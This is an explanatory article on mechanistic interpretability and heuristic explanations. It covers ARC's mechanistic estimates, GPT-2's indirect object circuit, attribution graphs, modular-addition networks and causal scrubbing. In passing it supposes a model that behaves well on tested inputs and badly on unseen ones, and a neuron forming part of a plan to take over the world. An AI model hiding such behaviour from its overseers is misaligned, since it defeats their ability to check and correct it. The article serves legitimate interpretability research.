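# Heuristic explanations of model behaviour, and explaining a model without understanding all its parts

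## What it means to explain a model's behaviour

A heuristic explanation of a neural network is an argument from the network's internal structure to a best guess about its behaviour. It is weaker than a proof, and anyone who points out further structure in the network can overturn it. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks do by studying the computations inside them. Researchers rarely understand a network completely. They may know which components produce a behaviour without knowing how each one works, or they may know the components well enough to estimate a result but not to prove it. Most of the theory of heuristic explanations comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that does theoretical research on AI alignment, and it concerns what researchers can predict from such partial knowledge.

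### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps. Its weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that define these steps. Training sets them by making small adjustments until the outputs score well. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each result. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer.

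The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models that serve as test cases for interpretability, includes a ten-weight network that takes in two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and is trained to output the position of the smaller one. Its two hidden neurons update once for each number. ARC's researchers also built a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1, which makes it simple enough to follow on paper. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is the first neuron minus the second, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is the reverse. The network outputs the position with the higher score. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly answers position 0. The hand-built network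 is always right. After a rescaling that does not change its answers, the trained network's weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones but different sizes, and it errs on roughly one random pair in 13,000.

Language models are many orders of magnitude larger, and most are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Each position in the text has its own list of activations, called the residual stream, and every component adds its output to that list. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a vector computed at one position with vectors computed at the others, turns the comparisons into shares that sum to one, and adds information from the other positions in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the activations by one matrix,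 usually producing a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Apart from a rescaling step, the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input's initial representation and everything the components have added so far, and a researcher can study each term separately.

Because of this additive layout, the network can naturally be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual way to find one. A researcher chooses a behaviour and a metric for it, decides how finely to divide the network, then removes the parts the behaviour does not need, checking after each removal that the metric still holds. *Many Circuits,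 One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they define the graph, which variables the experiments change, and how the evaluation measures agreement with the full model. The components may also be the wrong units. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

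### A behaviour as a number

To test an explanation one needs a precise statement of what it explains. ARC's work states a behaviour as an average: choose a probability distribution D over inputs, choose a score s for outputs, and take the expected value

E[s(M(x))], for inputs x from D,

where M is the model. For the ten-weight network the inputs are pairs of independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average is the network's accuracy, about 0.99992. The probability of a harmful output has the same form. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the score comes from a "catastrophe detector", a classifier that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, so that its average over D is the probability of catastrophe.

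The input distribution is part of the behaviour. The trained ten-weight network goes wrong only when its two inputs are within about one part in two thousand of each other, and the error then depends on which is larger. If the distribution contained only the pairs it gets wrong, the same network would have an accuracy of zero.

Many interpretability researchers would want more from an explanation than an average. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as better control. *AlgZoo* uses a narrower definition, in which explaining a model trained to reduce a particular penalty, called the loss, amounts to estimating that loss from the model's structure. This makes explanations easy to grade, since one can compare the estimate with the true loss.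 However, a correct estimate of the average loss may not show which inputs the model fails on. An estimate for a single model can also be right by luck, so Alignment Research Center researchers want a method to do well on average over many models trained from different random starting points.

### Sampling, proof and deduction

Suppose nobody has measured the accuracy of the ten-weight network. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the network on random pairs and average the scores. This is induction, because it infers the behaviour on all inputs from the behaviour on some. It requires no knowledge of the weights, and its expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, however complicated the network is. But it measures rare events poorly. If the error rate is 1 in 13,000, there is about a 46 per cent chance that 10,000 random pairs will include no errors, and the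 estimate will be a perfect score. The average also does not explain why the network gets that score.

A proof would instead guarantee a minimum accuracy. This is feasible for this network because the difference between its two scores is linear in the inputs on each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane, and one can check each region in turn. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this procedure fails for much deeper networks. Shorter proofs have to bound the worst that any interaction between components could do, which weakens the guarantee. In the extreme case, a proof that requires no computation establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent.

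The remaining option is to deduce a best guess from the weights. Before any analysis the guess is one half, since there are two possible answers. The signs and sizes of the weights then show that the network answers correctly throughout four of the six regions. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. In those regions the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network's answer therefore switches along a line tilted very slightly away from the true one, and the errors fill two thin wedges between the lines. Together the wedges span roughly 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC's researchers measured. The calculation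 takes a handful of operations, while sampling to the same precision takes tens of thousands of runs.

On so small a network, the deduction is nearly as good as a proof. The two differ when the network is too large for anyone to trace every interaction. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an approach for that case, which is to assume by default that there is no structure and make a best guess from whatever structure someone has pointed out. This is a heuristic explanation, and the number it yields is a mechanistic estimate. The default usually means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. The conclusion is defeasible, meaning that newly found structure can change it, as the analysis of the weights moved the guess from one half to almost one.

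Deduction differs from sampling in what one infers, and it can still involve running the network. Alignment Research Center researchers illustrate this with a network that returns 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. For the ten-weight network, the equivalent would be a hundred right answers on a hundred random pairs. Someone who samples concludes that the accuracy is close to 100 per cent. Someone who reasons only from structure, and has not yet found any, counts those hundred pairs as settled and leaves the guess for all the others at one half. This seems perverse when the network is harmless, but more sensible when the worry is that a model behaves well on every input anyone has tried and badly on some that nobody has. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition and offers the working rule that one should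 never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule allows inputs to be chosen at random for examination, so long as nobody extrapolates from them.

### The history of the term

The terminology has changed over a few years. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wrote of heuristic arguments and a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical statement or quantity and a set of such arguments and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They stressed that the idea was not new. Mathematicians had long used heuristic arguments about prime numbers, and Terence Tao had spelled out the principle in 2012. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on detecting anomalous behaviour, Neyman (2023) applied the phrase to networks, using it to mean a formal mechanistic explanation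 of why a model performs well on a set of inputs. A June 2024 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly used "heuristic explanation" and gave "heuristic argument" as an alternative. The preferred term in *AlgZoo* is "mechanistic estimate", which ARC researchers treat as essentially a synonym that refers more naturally to the number than to the reasoning behind it.

"Heuristic" describes the reasoning of the person or program analysing the network, and does not mean that the network itself uses rules of thumb.

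### Two kinds of partial understanding

A researcher can identify a circuit without understanding what its parts compute. In the ten-weight network, someone could replace activations, watch the output change, and establish that the answer depends on the difference between the two hidden neurons, without learning what either neuron computes. Claims about large models often have this form. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding that a certain MLP layer retrieves factual knowledge about Paris. This describes the layer's role, but not how it retrieves the knowledge or whether other components do the same job alongside it. The automated search in *MechRL* likewise finds circuits without interpreting what each component computes.

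Even when every part of a model is known, its overall behaviour can be too complicated to calculate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with all of a network's weights. Calculating the exact average output over all inputs is normally infeasible, so they estimate it by carrying an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. Their networks have random weights, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method would need to be adapted for trained networks.

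Progress on one gap does not bring progress on the other. Wu and colleagues obtain good estimates without assigning a meaning to any neuron. The reverse happened with a larger relative of the ten-weight network. This larger network has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. Alignment Research Center researchers worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons approximately compute. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. These descriptions are clear and appear to be correct, but the analysis has not led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Nobody has tracked the errors in the approximations, and most of the other neurons are more densely connected.

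Ordinary circuit research nevertheless combines the two kinds of partial understanding. One well-known circuit in an image model connects a curve-detecting neuron to a later one. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, researchers would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the earlier one's signal. Instead, they assume that no such neuron exists because no one has pointed one out, so Alignment Research Center researchers count the circuit as an informal heuristic explanation. The center's own programme also requires a numerical estimate. Most interpretability work aims for an account people can follow, whereas the explanations in *Competing with sampling* are input for an algorithm that computes the estimate, and they may be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

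## Circuits whose parts are left unexplained

Circuit researchers usually establish what each component passes on before they know how it does so, and they often leave the how unexplained. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how the model completes a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

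### The indirect object circuit

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They took the model's logit for the correct name, meaning its raw score for that name as the next word, and subtracted its logit for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

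A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task to 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal one head sent to a chosen destination with the signal it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered.

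The circuit begins at the second "John", where *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John", meaning that they draw information from that position. *Previous token heads* have meanwhile copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and *induction heads* at the second "John" attend to that word. Each route gives the second "John" a signal that the name is a repeat, along with the position of its first occurrence. At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal into the queries of the three *name mover heads*. Queries are vectors that help determine which positions a head attends to. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

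The remaining two classes complicate this explanation. The two *negative name mover heads* attend to names in the same way as the ordinary name movers, but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are missing, so removing all three ordinary name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

The evidence for some roles is quite specific. To check that name movers copy, the researchers applied each one's output weights directly to the internal representation of a name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on the position of "John" in the sentence, rather than the name itself. Replacing these heads' outputs with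 their outputs for sentences with altered positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

### Components known only by their roles

The class names describe what the heads do, but for several classes the 2022 analysis did not fully explain how they do it. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They did not check that the weights of the duplicate token heads really test whether two words are the same. Induction heads were already known from other work, where they continued repeated sequences, but the researchers did not investigate how the ones in this circuit come to signal a position. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later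 ones left the model unable to do the task, so they must contribute something essential.

Even so, the roles were enough to support a new prediction. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, then repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two people and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. In a control where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

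The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the figure of 23 per cent can't be derived from the roles. The researchers also found that in these passages the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their analysis had not covered this, because no sentence from the original templates contains a second "Mary". They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

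### Frozen attention and error nodes

Later work at the AI company Anthropic deliberately left some parts unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model computes a single output on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The graph records how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others.

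To make these influences add up exactly, the researchers record where each attention head attended on the prompt and hold that pattern fixed. Each influence is then the source's activation multiplied by a constant, and the influences on a feature sum to its input. But the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally", but because the attention pattern is fixed, it doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting question. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

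A second gap arises because the transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as error nodes, so that the graph's output matches the model's exactly. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming connections. Less is known about them than about S-inhibition heads, because the researchers know only their values on one prompt and cannot assign them a role. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

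Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they found the share hard to quantify. Some of the remaining cases have since become clearer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to explain attention patterns a few months later. Before normalisation, a head's attention score for a pair of positions has the form

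score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the position receiving information and the position supplying it, and W is a fixed matrix. If each residual stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, the product expands into one term for every pair of components. A researcher can rank the terms by size and see which pairs drew the head's attention.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the responsible heads combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" within those heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names instead. They also studied how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Injecting a "red"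 feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in these heads' attention calculation flipped the answer from yes to no. The researchers had guessed that the model would work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

The new method explains a head's score for each position but does not automatically identify what made other positions receive less attention. In the multiple-choice example, features marking "1945" as the correct answer steered the attention, but error nodes hid how those features arose. The researchers also had to stop using transcoders in order to credit each connection to particular heads, so influences passing through the MLPs are no longer linear. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes another approach, ACC++, which needs no replacement model and looks for the low-dimensional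 signals that cause a head to attend to a given word. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers have applied the analysis of feature pairs to the indirect object circuit, so work has begun on the attention patterns that nobody could explain in 2022.

### Connections ignored by default

The third kind of gap consists of connections that researchers never examined. The standard example is the curve circuit mentioned earlier, which comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose circuits Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described in 2020. A neuron that responds to curves of a particular orientation has strong positive weights to a later neuron that responds to similar curves, and researchers conclude from these weights that the first helps activate the second.

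The later neuron, however, adds up the signals from every neuron in the layer before it. Suppose the curve detector has an activation of 2 on a certain edge and a weight of 0.5 to the later neuron, so it contributes 1. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector", such as another neuron that also reaches 2 on every such edge but has a weight of −0.5, which would contribute −1 and cancel the curve detector's signal. The informal explanation instead assumes that the other neurons' contributions do not vary systematically with the curve, so on average the curve still adds 1.

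Opposing components occur in practice. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the same names as the name movers, but lower the model's scores for those names instead of raising them. Anyone who found only the name movers would overestimate how strongly the model favours "Mary". Wang and colleagues discovered the negative heads because they measured every head's direct effect on the output.

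Such a search is harder with features. Attribution graphs show only the features that are active on a prompt, but an inactive feature may matter because something has suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining an invented answer therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictitious "Michael Batkin". Without a hypothesis to suggest such a comparison, a researcher would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

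### Opening a closed part: modular addition

In networks that do modular addition, researchers later explained a part they had at first left unexplained. These networks receive two whole numbers a and b, each below some p, and output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 59, the answer for 40 and 30 is 11. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier explanations, both from 2023.

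In the first, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small transformer represents each number as an angle. It stores a as cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, all multiples of 2π/p. It then scores each possible answer c in proportion to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. They described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the MLP computes the outputs from the inputs.

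The second, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, concerned a variant in which attention is constant, so the network averages its representations of a and b. Averaging two points on a circle gives a point at the angle halfway between them, k(a + b)/2, and the MLP then has to double that angle. The average also lies closer to the centre, which multiplies the scores by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, which is only 3,481 pairs when p = 59. This check shows what the MLP does but doesn't explain why.

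Yip and colleagues found the reason in the weights. Nearly every one of the network's 512 MLP neurons responds mainly to a single frequency, with its own offset φᵢ, and the offset in its output weights is almost exactly twice the offset in its input. Apart from a scale factor, the neurons with frequency k together give answer c the score

Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ).

The offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so this sum approximates an integral in the way that a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width is wᵢ and whose height is the rest of the term. The exact area is

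∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

To see why, substitute u = φ + k(a + b)/2. The second factor becomes cos(2u − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine part leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of cos u · cos 2u over the half-circle where cos u is positive, and that integral is ⅔. The MLP thus uses numerical integration to double the angle from k(a + b)/2 to k(a + b).

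This account makes it possible to set an upper limit on the MLP's error without running it on any pair. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so the widths and offsets of the rectangles are enough to limit the gap between them and the true area. From these, Yip and colleagues calculated that the relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The true values, found by checking every input, are 0.03 to 0.05. The calculated limit is more than ten times the true error because they had no efficient way to calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Still, nobody could have derived any such limit from the earlier description of the MLP's role.

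The new account also explained why the network's scores did not match the doubling description. According to that description, the scores should be weak whenever k(a − b) is close to π, because the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is then close to zero. But a formula without this factor fitted the actual scores better, explaining 98 per cent of their variance instead of 86 per cent. The discrepancy remained puzzling until Yip and colleagues looked inside the neurons and found that most also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the first. This adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the correct answer when the main signal is weak. The earlier description of the MLP's role was therefore slightly wrong.

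The explanation does not cover every network of this type. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, except for neurons dominated by a constant term. In these 100 networks, the integration error was below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the combinations of network and frequency.

### When a part may stay closed

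In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver analysed explanation in biology as the description of mechanisms, meaning entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some result. They called a description that still contains black boxes a *mechanism sketch*. They also noted that every field has a level at which its explanations stop. Molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and their field accepts explanations that leave out the underlying physics.

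Craver later warned that words such as "inhibit", "encode" and "process" can hide a gap in an explanation, since they indicate that a component does something without specifying what. "S-inhibition head" is a fair example, because the name gives only the component's functional role, or contribution to the larger system. Philosophers disagree about whether roles can be enough. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that an analysis in terms of roles is a sketch, to be completed by describing the parts that fill them. Daniel Weiskopf replied the same year that a model in psychology can fully explain a capacity without corresponding to identifiable physical parts. In 2024, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook applied the mechanistic approach to neural networks, arguing that AI researchers should adopt the life sciences' strategies for discovering how a system is organised, because explaining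 isolated pieces does not reveal how the whole works.

In biology, a black box is usually something nobody has been able to observe, but researchers can read every weight in a neural network and calculate every activation exactly. The modular-addition MLP was a black box only because nobody had a description of it shorter than its weights or a full table of its outputs. Treating a part as a black box is therefore a choice about which description to use, and this raises the question of when that choice is safe.

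Suppose a part turns its input u into f(u), and researchers describe its role by a simpler function r(u). They can use r in place of f if the two agree closely on the values of u that arise when the network processes inputs from the distribution D, and if any remaining disagreement has little effect on the score being explained. The two functions may differ on other values of u. For example, "attends to the second mention of the subject" adequately describes an S-inhibition head on Wang and colleagues' templates, but not on passages that repeat both names.

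The condition is stricter than it looks for two reasons. First, small disagreements can accumulate. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both a model and its replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. Second, to predict the effect of an edit to the network, the roles must also hold on the altered activations, and those of the backup name movers do not. Someone relying on a description of them that is correct in normal operation would wrongly predict that GPT-2 small fails once the three name movers are removed.

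For modular addition, researchers could check that the condition holds by trying all 3,481 pairs. Nobody can try every sentence, so the evidence for a head's role comes from a sample, and an explanation that relies on that role depends on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble the sampled ones. The Alignment Research Center's approach is meant to avoid this assumption. A purely mechanistic estimate would have to derive the role from the part's weights, at least approximately, as Yip and colleagues did.

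### Readable neurons and complete accounts

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the smallest parts of a network are mostly simple to read, which would make all of this easier. His essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* challenges the belief, which his own earlier work helped to spread, that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. A standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

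Cammarata's figures for language models come from two audits. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces his results for Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, the Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

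Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come. The sampling error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Cammarata's examples include a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as a single meaning that grew branches. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still combine separate meanings. Mowshowitz cautions that the figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not directly comparable.

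Separate evidence supports a more modest version of the claim, that neurons are a reasonable unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into interpretable units. They could therefore trace circuits directly through the neurons. Their result does not establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

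Nanda's other objection would apply even if Cammarata's figures were exactly right. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects the problem to shrink as researchers label more of the network, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. That may happen, but a label such as "pointed objects" describes only the inputs that usually activate a neuron. It leaves out the offshoots and weak activations, and does not specify how later layers use the neuron's output in combination with thousands of others. The 432-weight network described earlier shows the difficulty on a small scale, since clear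 descriptions of some of its neurons did not lead to an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

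## Testing a partial explanation by changing the model's internals

Researchers can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it, running the network on a set of inputs, and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. They don't need to understand how the circuit's parts work, because those parts keep their original weights. The result depends heavily on how the researchers disable the rest of the network.

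### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on a different input, chosen at random.

Suppose an attention head outputs 10 on half of all sentences and 12 on the other half, depending on which name comes first. Zero ablation removes this difference, but it also removes a constant of about 11 that later components may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant but supplies 11, a value the head never produces. Resample ablation supplies 10 or 12 at random, so later components receive normal values that are unrelated to the current sentence.

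For the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the model needs to find the answer. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), argued instead for resampling, which swaps in the component's activation from another input. This directly tests whether the activation carries information about the current input that matters for the behaviour. When researchers call a component unimportant, they mean that it carries no such information, and rarely that the network would work just as well if someone deleted it.

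### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when everything outside C is ablated. C \ K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the full model, so that this gap is small:

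|F(M) − F(C)|.

It is *complete* if the circuit and the model also stay close when both lose the same components. For every set K of components in the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|.

It is *minimal* if every component v in the circuit makes a difference in some setting. For each v there should be a set K, not containing v, that makes this gap large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

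A model with built-in redundancy shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose two separate chains of components, a₁ → a₂ and b₁ → b₂, each do the whole task, and the model gives a logit difference of 4 as long as either chain works. A circuit containing only the first chain is perfectly faithful, since F(M) and F(C) are both 4. But if K is the whole first chain, removing K from both leaves the circuit with a score of 0, while the model still scores 4. This gap shows that the circuit is missing a chain. A circuit with both chains passes this test. It is also minimal, even though removing a₁ alone changes nothing, because removing a₁ after the second chain is gone takes the score from 4 to 0.

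For the indirect object circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both the circuit and the model, the two still performed similarly. They then searched for sets that would widen the gap, adding one component at a time, and found some with a gap of up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it looked better than the fuller circuit on faithfulness alone, despite its known omissions.

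Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. Other published circuits contain more removable parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six of them. In two, removing a fifth of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

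### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which components matter, and causal scrubbing also tests what those components are supposed to represent. The researcher writes the hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. The graph G is the network's actual computation, and the graph I is a simpler computation that serves as the interpretation. The mapping assigns each node of I to a node of G, and if one node feeds another in I, the corresponding nodes in G must be connected too. The mapping does not specify how an activation encodes a value.

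In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers, and its nodes A, B and C feed a fourth node, D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis leaves out C and the third number.

This determines which activations a researcher may swap. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so A's activation on one input should work equally well for the other. The same is true of D, but not of B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

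The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once, working backwards from the output. For the input (5, 6, 7), one run could go as follows:

1. D should represent "true", so the algorithm picks a random input for which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it picks a random input that matches (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, it picks one that matches on the second number, say (2, 3, 6).
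3. It computes A from the first number, 4, and fills in the other two numbers from a random input. It computes B from the second number, 3, in the same way.
4. It takes C's activation from another random input, with no conditions.
5. It feeds these activations into D and compares the network's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the answer should survive, even though the network has now worked from a mixture of unrelated inputs. The algorithm repeats this many times and calculates the average loss. The share of performance recovered is

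(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the network's normal loss and L_shuffled is its loss when someone randomly reassigns the correct answers. A perfect hypothesis scores 100 per cent.

If the hypothesis does not mention a part, such as node C, causal scrubbing treats the omission as a claim that the part is irrelevant and gives it an activation from a random input. If the part does carry useful information, performance usually falls. The hypothesis does state the role of node A, even though it doesn't explain how A works. A therefore runs on its original weights, and nobody needs to know how it compares a number with 3 to run the test.

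The test can also miss an omission. The negative name movers lower the score of the right name, so scrambling them may improve performance and make an incomplete hypothesis look complete. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most. Its researchers took from the Alignment Research Center the view that added detail could always overturn an explanation.

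### A test on balanced parentheses

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is unbalanced because its second ")" has no earlier "(" to match, even though the string has equal numbers of each symbol.

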